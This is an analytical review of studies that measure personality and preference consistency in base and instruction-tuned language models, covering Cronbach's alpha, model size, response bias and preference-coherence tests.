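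Normalized entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. It is 0 if one option receives all the probability and 1 if every option receives the same amount. The entropy of people's answers varies a lot from question to question. It is high for a question about sex, since the sexes are almost equally common, and low for a question about giving birth in the past year, since few respondents have. In the base models, entropy hardly depended on the question but rose steadily with model size. A reader could easily have mistaken this rise for a sign that larger models give more considered answers.

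The cause was mostly a preference for option A, which was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged the results over different answer orders, so that each answer appeared under each letter equally often. The trend with size disappeared, and the base models' averaged answers had a normalized entropy of about 1 regardless of model size or question. The base models had been responding to the layout of the options and hardly at all to their content.

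After the same averaging, the instruction-tuned models' entropy varied much more between questions than the base models' did, so the content of the questions now affected the answers. But the tuned models preferred option A about as strongly as the base models, and their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model closest to the human data, gave answers nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

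A model has no sex or income to report, so an even spread of answers may be reasonable for some of these questions, and it is weak evidence of how well a base model could answer as a described person. All the answer formats that Serapio-García and colleagues used for their personality questionnaires ran from low to high, so a base model's preference for a particular number could look like an opinion about the item. Repeating the comparison with the scale in both directions, for both models in each pair, would help distinguish the two.

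### Newer pairs

The newest base models in the original comparison date from 2023. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six pairs of small models, most of them newer: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Each model answered the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control and goal-directed behaviour. The researchers collected 27 answers per item by combining three default system prompts, three temperatures and three repeated runs, and did not use biographical personas.

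The tuned models' scores varied significantly less across these repetitions on every trait except agreeableness, or five of the six. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because the text gives 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60 to 66%. The caption refers to median absolute deviation, so the percentages may be based on different measures of spread.

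This test measures stability across repeated runs, although Han and colleagues describe it as a test of internal consistency. The result therefore supports only one part of the original claim, that tuned models give steadier answers than base models.

Their analysis of how traits relate to one another addresses the question more directly. In the tuned models, self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and extraversion, and fell with neuroticism, mostly as human research would predict. In the base models, only the relations with conscientiousness and agreeableness were statistically significant, and both were weaker. The researchers pooled repeated answers from six models in each group, so the many data points come from only a few independent models. A few models that score favourably on every trait could produce much of the pattern.

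A third study found a much smaller difference between base and tuned models. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), a clinical questionnaire with 567 true-or-false statements. They designed the prompt for both kinds of model, so a base model can complete it without having learned to follow instructions. The prompt is a first-person text in which someone describes themselves, mentions a statement from the test and starts to report their answer. It stops just before "true" or "false".

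Each prompt combined one of 100 everyday personas with a description of a strong, weak or reversed psychological tendency, such as depression. The researchers checked whether the model's score on the relevant scale moved in the right direction. In the Qwen2 and Llama 3 families, large instruction-tuned models got the direction right in 98 to 100% of cases for strong tendencies and 95 to 97% for reversed ones. Versions without instruction tuning were only about 4% less accurate on average.

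That 4% is hard to reconcile with the near-total failure of the base models in the original study, but MindShift used newer models, offered two options instead of five, and described the measured tendency directly in the prompt. It is also easier to shift answers in the right direction than to give 60 answers that are consistent with one another. A model could shift its answers to most "depression" items correctly when the prompt describes someone with no hope for the future, and still answer inconsistently when the prompt mentions only a pet and a favourite food. The completion-style prompt probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much.

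MindShift excluded a tuned model, Falcon-7B Instruct, because it answered "true" to 96% of the statements. The MMPI-2, unlike ordinary Big Five questionnaires, has built-in scales that detect this kind of answering. Among the remaining models, alphas were mostly around 0.8, close to human figures, but they were untrustworthy where another built-in scale detected contradictory answers to related statements.

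### What tuning could change

Instruction tuning could raise alpha by improving at least three separate skills, and a tester can check for each.

Instruction tuning may teach a model to use the answer format. Google trained Flan-PaLM on the FLAN collection, which includes many tasks with a fixed list of answer options, so the model had practised choosing from a list before it was given a questionnaire. If the base model's main problem is that it lacks this practice, it should assign much less total probability to valid ratings than the tuned model does.

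Tuning may also help the model apply the scale correctly to reverse-keyed items. A model given a shy persona should rate "I am an extrovert" low and "I am an introvert" high, which requires it to combine the description, the item and the meaning of the numbers. If base PaLM's ratings rose and fell together regardless of wording, it lacked this skill.

The third possibility is that the tuned model follows the persona more closely, which would raise alpha without reducing random error. Both models in a matched pair receive the same persona descriptions but may respond to them differently, so the tester still needs to compare the variance of their trait scores.

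Serapio-García and colleagues found that reliability and validity improved alongside reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning, and they suggest that the same mechanisms explain both sets of improvements. This is plausible, and if it is right, a low alpha in a base model would mainly reflect poor test-taking.

### What the pairs cannot separate

These comparisons don't separate the effects of supervised training on example responses from those of preference training, and Han and colleagues group the two together. The Flan-PaLM result shows that preference training isn't necessary for high alphas, since Google tuned that model on the FLAN examples. But Llama 2-Chat went through both stages, so comparing it with its base model can't show what each contributed. Preference training might make answers more coherent, or it might mainly make them more flattering, which can also raise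 alpha.

Models with published intermediate versions allow a more precise test. The Allen Institute for AI has released four versions of OLMo 2 7B: the base model, the model after supervised tuning, the model after preference training, and the final model. Han and colleagues compared the base and final versions, but a tester could give the same questionnaire to all four and see at which stage alpha rises. If most of the increase came with supervised tuning, the likelier cause would be practice with instructions and answer formats. If alpha rose a lot after preference training, the tester would need to check whether the model had simply begun to describe itself more favourably.

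These comparisons also don't show whether base models are unable to answer consistently or were just given an unsuitable prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompts, which may have suited the tuned models better because they gave instructions and asked for a rating, the kind of request tuned models have learned to handle. The prompts included no worked examples because the researchers thought examples would bias the answers they wanted to measure.

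Examples can show a base model how to use the rating scale without mentioning personality. A tester could include ratings of plain factual statements, such as a 5 for "Ice is colder than steam" and a 1 for "Steam is colder than ice". The examples should use every point on the scale equally often and include statements with opposite meanings. Their order should vary, because a base model might otherwise repeat the last rating. Both the base and tuned models should be tested with and without the same examples.

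If the base model's alpha then rose close to that of its tuned partner, most of the original difference would have come from the prompt. If it stayed near zero, it would be more likely that the base model lacks the ability, though another prompt might still work. The existing pairs show only that tuned models usually give far more consistent answers than base models of the same size when given an instruction-style prompt with no examples.

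## Comparing instruction-tuned models of different sizes

Larger instruction-tuned models usually give more consistent questionnaire answers than smaller ones from the same family, but size has a smaller and less regular effect than tuning. Serapio-García and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM and Llama 2-Chat at three sizes each and GPT-4o at two. They also compared Mistral 7B Instruct with Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a larger model from the same developer with a different architecture.

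### Results within each family

All models answered under the same 1,250 persona profiles. In the table, the matching (convergent) correlation is the average correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait, and the non-matching correlation is the average for different traits. The standard for discriminant validity was a gap of at least 0.40 between the two. Openness had the lowest alpha in every model listed.

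| Model | Alpha, openness | Highest alpha of the five traits | Matching correlation | Non-matching correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
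| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Flan-PaLM gives the clearest evidence that size has an effect, because all five alphas rose with both increases in size. For the smallest model, Flan-PaLM 8B, the correlation between the two questionnaires varied widely by trait, which averages don't show. Its neuroticism scores correlated above 0.80, while its openness scores correlated below 0.40.

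All five alphas for Llama 2-Chat rose between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Between 13 and 70 billion, three fell slightly and two did not change. Serapio-García and colleagues correctly report that reliability improved with size, but they compare the smallest and largest models, which does not show that the improvement stopped at 13 billion.

GPT-4o had a higher alpha than GPT-4o mini on every trait. The largest increase was from Mistral 7B Instruct to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, where alpha for neuroticism rose from 0.45 to 0.93 and the gap from 0.09 to 0.40.

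The base versions of Llama 2 stayed near zero on both alpha and the matching correlation at all three sizes, so the effect of size depends on tuning, at least with these prompts. Llama 2 is the only base family in the study with three sizes, since the researchers tested base PaLM only at 62 billion parameters.

Criterion validity followed size less closely. Conscientiousness should correlate with valuing achievement, and this correlation was stronger in Llama 2-Chat 7B (0.51) than in either larger Llama 2-Chat model. It was also slightly stronger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o.

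Seven of the 18 models meet the discriminant standard of 0.40 in one of the preprint's tables, and five do in another. The tables differ on Llama 2-Chat 70B, as already noted, and on GPT-4o mini, whose gap is 0.43 in the first table and 0.38 in the second. Jung and colleagues count eight models with high reliability and validity, the same number that have a positive overall rating in the preprint's summary. That rating also covers how well a model takes on a requested personality, and one of the eight, Llama 2-Chat 13B, has a gap of only 0.29.

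### Consistency and separation improve at different sizes

The gap between matching and non-matching correlations can widen because matching scores agree more or because non-matching scores agree less. From Flan-PaLM 8B to 62B, the matching correlation rose by 0.18 and the non-matching one did not change. From 62B to 540B, the matching correlation rose by only 0.03 and the non-matching one fell by 0.07. In Llama 2-Chat, both correlations jumped between 7B and 13B, and the non-matching one fell only at 70B. In both families, the models became consistent before they got better at distinguishing between traits.

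A wider gap can reflect less random error rather than better separation. Random error shrinks matching and non-matching correlations in roughly the same proportion, so a less noisy model will show a wider gap even if it confuses the traits just as much. Dividing the non-matching correlation by the matching one roughly removes this effect. The ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.53 to 0.43 in Flan-PaLM and from 0.75 to 0.66 to 0.49 in Llama 2-Chat, so separation did improve with size in those families. It is 0.47 for both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's wider gap is about what less noise alone would produce.

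GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores were highly reliable but poorly separated. Its alphas ran from 0.88 to 0.95, close to GPT-4o mini's, and its matching correlation of 0.84 was slightly higher than GPT-4o mini's. But its non-matching correlation was 0.55, a gap of only 0.28. Two scores that correlate at 0.55 share about 30% of their variance, whereas the Big Five correlate only weakly in people.

A persona that changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one trait therefore tended to change its scores on the others too. The model may have described some personas favourably and others unfavourably, or it may have overgeneralized from small clues, for example by treating an organized person as calm and kind too. Comparing alpha alone would show almost no difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

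### The ceiling on alpha

The IPIP-NEO scales are long, which shrinks the differences between high alphas. The table shows the size of this effect for Flan-PaLM's conscientiousness scale. For each alpha, it gives the corresponding mean correlation between items and the alpha that ten items with the same mean correlation would have.

| Model | Alpha, 60 items | Mean correlation between items | Alpha, 10 items |
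|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Increasing model size from 62B to 540B raised alpha by only 0.02, half as much as the previous size increase, but raised the mean correlation by more than that increase did. Serapio-García and colleagues also describe GPT-4o's reliability as only modestly better than GPT-4o mini's. For extraversion, alpha rises from 0.93 to 0.97, while the mean correlation nearly doubles, from 0.18 to 0.35.

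Published alphas above about 0.95 are too coarse to rank models. An alpha reported as 0.98, rounded to two decimals, could come from a mean correlation anywhere from 0.39 to 0.52. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the 50 persona descriptions count as 50 independent respondents, the usual formula puts the 95% confidence interval for an alpha of 0.95 at about 0.93 to 0.97. When two models answered under the same personas, a tester can compare them more precisely than this interval suggests by resampling the descriptions and recalculating the difference in alpha each time.

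An easy remedy is to score random sets of ten items per trait from the existing answers, which brings alpha back to a range where differences between models are visible. The problem also occurs with a newer questionnaire written specifically for chatbots, for which Contreras found alphas between 0.930 and 0.974. These figures describe his whole panel of 25 models, so they don't show whether larger models are more reliable.

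### What else changes with size

The models differ in training as well as size. Flan-PaLMChilla has 62 billion parameters, like Flan-PaLM 62B, but Google trained it with a "compute-optimal" recipe, which balances the number of parameters against the amount of training text. Its gap was 0.48, compared with 0.41 for Flan-PaLM 62B. This improvement was about two thirds as large as the one from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Its alpha for openness was also higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.84, though this excludes one item that the researchers had to drop.

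The jump from Mistral to Mixtral is even harder to attribute to size. Mixtral has less than twice as many active parameters as Mistral 7B, but it stores many more parameters than it uses at once. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture may have contributed. Comparing the GPT models doesn't show the effect of size either, because OpenAI has not published how large they are.

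Larger models also follow persona prompts more closely, which raises alpha even if their answers are no less noisy. In a separate experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues asked models for the lowest and highest level of each trait. The gap between the two median scores, averaged over the five traits, grew with model size.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM (8B, 62B, 540B) | 2.01 | 3.02 | 3.67 |
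| Llama 2-Chat (7B, 13B, 70B) | 1.55 | 2.73 | 3.14 |

A rough calculation suggests that most of the rise in alpha could come from stronger reactions to the persona, with only a modest fall in noise. The ratio alpha / (1 − alpha) equals the true-score variance divided by the error variance of the scale score. From Flan-PaLM 8B to 540B, this ratio grew by a factor of about 4.5 on average across the five traits. If the biographical personas move scores in proportion to the explicit requests, the true-score variance alone would have grown by a factor of about 3.5. Proportionality is a large assumption, because the biographies are much vaguer than a request for extreme extraversion.

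Finally, size may be a proxy for general capability, since larger models in a family are usually also better at reading and reasoning. One way to separate the two is to compare models of about the same size from different generations, such as a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023 and a more capable one from 2025. If alpha is higher for the newer model, parameter count can't explain the increase.

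### Earlier and newer tests

The idea of systematically measuring personality in language models predates these comparisons. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* introduced the Machine Personality Inventory, a questionnaire based on human personality research. Jiang, Xu and colleagues wanted a quantitative framework to replace case-by-case observations that models behave like people.

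The models in the size comparisons above date from 2022 to 2024, and newer families may behave differently. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) tested base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 at four sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and of Llama 3 at 1, 3 and 8 billion. They used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires on topics including empathy, loneliness and the Big Five. Each prompt contained one student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model predicted that student's answers to the other six.

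The researchers compared the pattern of correlations between scales in the models' answers with the pattern in the students' own answers, and found a closer match in larger models. They also calculated a slope, which is 1 if a model's correlations are as strong as the students' and above 1 if they are stronger. They did not calculate alpha for the models.

| Tuned model | Slope |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.52 |
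| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.35 |

The correlations get stronger with size in both families, as the older results would predict, and exceed the human level starting somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A test that treated stronger correlations as better would rank Qwen 2.5 14B first, although Llama 3 3B is closest to the students on this measure. Unreliability in the students' answers weakens the human correlations, which explains part of the gap, but after correcting for it Hsu and colleagues still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in the models with at least 7 billion parameters.

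Their base models did far better than those of Serapio-García and colleagues. Base Llama 3 8B had a slope of 1.00 and base Qwen 2.5 14B had a slope of 1.28, so both were clearly using the content of the items. The difference may be partly because the models are newer, but the prompts may matter as much. Every prompt listed items that the student had already answered, which shows a base model how to use a rating scale. The finding that size doesn't help base models may therefore hold only for prompts without examples.

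### The same claim about preferences

Researchers have also claimed that larger models have more coherent preferences. Their work uses no personas, so a larger model can't look more coherent just because it follows a persona better.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed chat models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would prefer one outcome to the other.

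They then looked for cycles in the models' preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10 and $10 to a kayak has a cycle, so no ranking can represent its preferences. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time.

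Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single scale of value could account for a model's choices. They gave each outcome a normal distribution of value, with mean μ and variance σ², so that

probability of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted values predicted choices more accurately in larger models. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge with scale, though they plotted cycles against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They also pooled models from several families, including five whose developers don't publish sizes. Strictly speaking, the trend relates coherence to capability.

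Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, disputed the conclusion with a different test. They took outcomes from the same collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, forming a "ladder" from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders after checks by human reviewers and another model. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. If the rate fell at any step up the ladder, the whole seven-point curve failed.

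The table gives the percentage of curves that passed for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.4. It also shows how often each model preferred the better of two versions from the same ladder in direct comparisons.

| Model | Curves passed, reasoning off | Curves passed, reasoning on | Direct comparisons, reasoning off | Direct comparisons, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
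| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning, so coherence on this test did not simply rise with size. Letting the model reason before it answered helped at every size, and Nano with reasoning beat the full-sized model without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than size.

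The evidence for that conclusion comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised the pass rate by only 4 points in Opus 4.6 and 2 points in Nemotron-3-Super, and it lowered the rate from 79.5% to 70.7% in the hybrid version of GLM-4.5. The evidence against an effect of size also comes mostly from GPT-5.4. The researchers note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), and suggest that this could make the smaller model more coherent, which would hide any effect of size.

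### Why the two preference tests disagree

The two results are more compatible than they look. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will often differ greatly in value, so a model can rank them without a cycle even if its judgements are rough. Neighbouring versions on a ladder differ only slightly, so small errors can reverse their order.

The ladder test is also stricter. A single dip anywhere in the six steps fails the whole curve. A model fails if it chooses version 4 over some outside statement 50% of the time and version 5 only 48% of the time, although such a small dip need not create a cycle. If the steps were independent, GPT-5.4 Mini's 74.3% with reasoning would correspond to a dip in about 5% of steps, and the full-sized model's 58.6% to about 9%. When the researchers compared versions directly, which is closer to what Mazeika and colleagues did, the larger GPT-5.4 models did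 slightly better in both modes, though all the scores were near the maximum.

The pass rate has its own weakness, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the outside statement, however good the alternative became, would score 100%. Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate of any model tested, but its average curves are notably flat, and it shows a statistically significant upward trend less often than any other model. The base version of GLM-4.5 shows the reverse pattern, with a significant trend in 87.4% of comparisons but a pass rate of only 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues read its preferences from probabilities, which can differ slightly at every step. They sampled the other models' answers at temperature 0, where repeated trials should nearly always agree and ties are common. This difference in method may explain part of the gap between base and tuned GLM-4.5.

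The range of models also matters. Mazeika and colleagues included chat models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and models that small have plenty of room to improve. The GPT-5.4 models are all recent and capable, and their order of size comes from their names because OpenAI has not published parameter counts. Running both tests on the seven tuned Qwen 2.5 models that Mazeika and colleagues used (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) would show whether the disagreement comes from the tests or the models.

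## Separating response bias from trait in the reliability figures

A high alpha can come from answering habits unrelated to what the items say. The best known is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. Sühr and colleagues measured it in 2023 in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B chat. They gave each model a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without a persona and compared the results with answers from about a million people who had taken it online.

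One measure of response bias is the average of the forward-keyed items minus the average of the reverse-keyed items after recoding. A respondent who pays attention to content should score near zero. One that always answers 5 averages 5 on the forward-keyed items and, after recoding, 1 on the reverse-keyed items, for a score of 4. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, but the difference from people was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, which was very rare among people.

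This calculation pools all five traits, so real differences between traits can affect the result if some traits have more reverse-keyed items than others. Later work avoids this by measuring bias separately for each trait.

### How bias turns into consistency

Response bias affects alpha only if it varies between respondents. Suppose some respondents favour 4s and 5s and others favour 2s and 3s, regardless of the items' content. If every item is forward-keyed, respondents who score high on one item will also score high on the rest, and alpha will be high. If half the items are reverse-keyed, alpha falls below zero, for the reason given earlier for base PaLM.

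Adding trait variance T to the formulas used for base PaLM gives the general case. B is the variance of the bias, E the error variance of each item, and f and q the numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items among the k on the scale:

variance of the total score = k²T + (f − q)²B + kE

sum of the item variances = k(T + B + E)

The trait contributes the same amount however the items are keyed, but how much bias contributes depends on the imbalance between f and q. The table gives alpha for a ten-item scale. Half of each item's variance is random error, and the other half comes from the trait, from bias, or equally from both.

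| Forward and reverse items | Alpha, trait only | Alpha, equal trait and bias | Alpha, bias only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.91 | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | −1.11 |

On the all-forward questionnaire, alpha is 0.91 whether respondents differ in the trait or only in how much they like high numbers. Balanced keying makes pure bias easy to detect, but it is much less sensitive to a mixture of bias and trait. Even when bias is as large as the trait, alpha on the balanced scale still passes the 0.70 minimum. An acceptable alpha on a balanced scale therefore suggests that some of the variance depends on item content, but not that bias is small.

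### Estimating trait and bias from the same answers

Meyer and colleagues write each answer as the sum of four parts:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The midpoint of a 1 to 5 scale is 3. Positive bias raises answers to both kinds of item, and negative bias lowers them.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Let F be the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, both before recoding. Then

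F = trait + bias

R = 6 − trait + bias

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

Suppose a model's mean answer is 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would report an extraversion score of 4.2, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would recode 3.4 to 2.6 and conclude that the model was fairly introverted.

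The two scores differ by 1.6, and this gap is always twice the bias. Sühr and colleagues measured the same kind of gap, so their results correspond to a bias of 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models.

Bias mostly cancels out of a score when the scale has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The IPIP-NEO neuroticism scale has 33 and 27, so a model with the same two means on that scale would score 3.48, only 0.08 above its trait estimate.

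The equations don't account for the limits of the scale. A model with a trait level of 4.8 and a bias of 0.8 should average 5.6 on the forward-keyed items, but the highest possible answer is 5. The estimates would be 4.5 for the trait and 0.5 for the bias, both too low. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a trait estimate of exactly 3, which looks like a moderate personality but only means that the items had no effect on its answers.

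### From a correlation to the bias share

The same equations show whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. Across respondents, differences in trait push F and R in opposite directions, while differences in bias push them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent and each mean covers enough items for the noise to be negligible,

covariance of F and R = B − T

variance of F = variance of R = B + T

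Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation between F and R:

correlation = (B − T) / (B + T)

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = B / (B + T) = (1 + correlation) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in trait, 0 means that trait and bias contribute equally to their differences, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. If trait and bias are not independent, the sign of the correlation still shows which varies more, but the formula exaggerates the difference between their contributions.

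### Results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied this method to 56 tuned models without personas. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The human comparison data for the IPIP-NEO came from 20,993 people.

The last column of the table applies the formula to the published 95% confidence intervals for the models' correlations.

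| Trait | Correlation of F and R, people | Correlation of F and R, models | Interval for the models' bias share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 79–92% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 73–89% |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 85–94% |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 71–88% |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 76–90% |

Response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models and 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Five models, including one with 30 billion parameters, answered every item with the same number. Without those five, the models' correlations fell to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies a bias share of about 78 to 87%. The intervals are probably too narrow, because their calculation treats models from the same developer as independent.

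These percentages are shares of the variance between models, so they don't measure how much of any one model's answer is bias. If bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the trait has 0.9, the bias share is 10%. If the trait's standard deviation is only 0.12, the share rises to 86% with the same amount of bias. The models in the study had similar trait estimates, mostly near the midpoint, so part of the contrast with people arises because people's personalities vary more.

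The researchers then widened the comparison to 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five were the IPIP-NEO scales, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires and choice tasks. In some of the tasks, the respondent chooses between two gambles labelled A and B. If the riskier gamble is always B, a preference for risk can't be distinguished from a preference for the letter B. Swapping the labels on some of the problems helps separate the two, much as reverse-keyed items help separate a trait from a tendency to agree.

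Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the mean correlation between items. Models looked less consistent on more balanced instruments. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the mean correlation between items averaged 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the mean correlation was close to zero and some alphas were negative, the lowest being −0.52 on one of the choice tasks.

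The corresponding correlation in people was −0.41. People were less consistent than the models on instruments with only forward-keyed items and more consistent on the balanced ones, as we would expect if response bias had inflated the models' figures.

The pattern held under ten combinations of prompting method, way of reading the answers and option order, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the pattern either. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", which language models often handle badly, but dropping the items with a "not" from the IPIP-NEO analysis barely changed the results.

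Meyer and colleagues conclude that reliability vanishes on fully balanced instruments. That is too strong for long scales, where a mean correlation that looks like zero on a graph can still produce a high alpha. If random error makes up half of each item's variance on the neuroticism scale, which has a bias share of 84%, the mean correlation between items is only 0.08, but alpha is 0.83. The score is fairly reliable because the bias cancels across 60 items while the small differences in trait add up. The study's supplement lists alpha for each instrument, and the five long scales are worth checking separately before accepting the general conclusion.

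### Model size and the direction of bias

Size made little difference to bias. Among the 46 open models, larger models had slightly less bias on all five traits, but the correlations with the logarithm of the parameter count were only −0.14 to −0.25, and none was statistically significant. With a sample this small, only correlations stronger than about −0.29 would be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers split the panel at 7.5 billion parameters, consistency fell by about the same amount in both halves under balanced keying.

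The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and was in between on neuroticism. Only ten proprietary models were tested. Their sizes are mostly unknown, so the result is evidence about capability or training more than size.

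Meyer and colleagues also compared each model with the average person and found that even the proprietary models were consistently more biased. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in people's answers. But averaging also cancels out individuals' opposite biases, which makes people look less biased than they are. Comparing models with individual people seems fairer, and by that measure the best models are close to the human range on some traits.

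Some models gave answers that were too high on both kinds of item, and others gave answers that were too low, so only some of this bias is agreement bias. Sühr and colleagues had suggested that preference training might cause agreement bias, since the people who rate a model's responses may reward it for agreeing with them. That would not explain the models whose answers were too low, and Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

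*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found no general tendency to agree. Braun asked five tuned models to classify passages from legal texts. A neutral version of each question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked either whether the model agreed or whether it disagreed that the first option was correct. In English, all five models endorsed the first option less often in the "agree" version than in the neutral one.

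Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" even when it signals agreement, but his figures for the "disagree" version don't support this well. He compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models had picked the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. All five models answered "no" 31 to 85% less often than they had picked that option. On this reading, they tended to reject the statement in both versions, though a preference for the first option in the neutral version could have the same effect. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Testers should therefore measure the direction of bias in the format they are using rather than assume that it runs towards agreement.

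### Why persona studies still find high alphas

Serapio-García and colleagues found alphas of 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B on the same IPIP-NEO scales. The two sets of results seem to contradict each other. The kind of bias described here can't explain the high persona alphas, because 40 to 60% of the items on each IPIP-NEO scale are reverse-keyed. If bias moves all items by about the same amount and nothing else varies, alpha can't exceed 0.59 on a 60-item scale with 36 items keyed one way and 24 the other, even with no random error. On the neuroticism scale, alpha would be negative.

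The persona prompts must therefore have moved forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions. Either coherent role-play or a tendency to describe some personas more favourably than others would have this effect.

The two studies also measure different variation. Meyer and colleagues compared models, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared persona profiles within one model. A bias that stays the same under every profile adds no variance, so it doesn't affect a persona-based alpha. If a model added 0.8 points to every answer under every persona, its alpha would not change as long as the answers stayed within the ends of the scale. The same model could stand out as heavily biased in a panel of 56 models, so both studies could be right about it.

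The persona results also limit how much bias could have varied between profiles. On a long, nearly balanced scale, the mean correlation between items is approximately the trait's share of the variance in a single answer, and bias and noise make up the rest. "Trait" here covers anything that moves the two kinds of item in opposite directions. For Flan-PaLM 540B on conscientiousness, the mean correlation was about 0.45, so bias can account for at most 55% of the systematic differences between profiles. For Llama 2-Chat 7B on neuroticism, it was about 0.06, which gives a much less informative limit of 94%.

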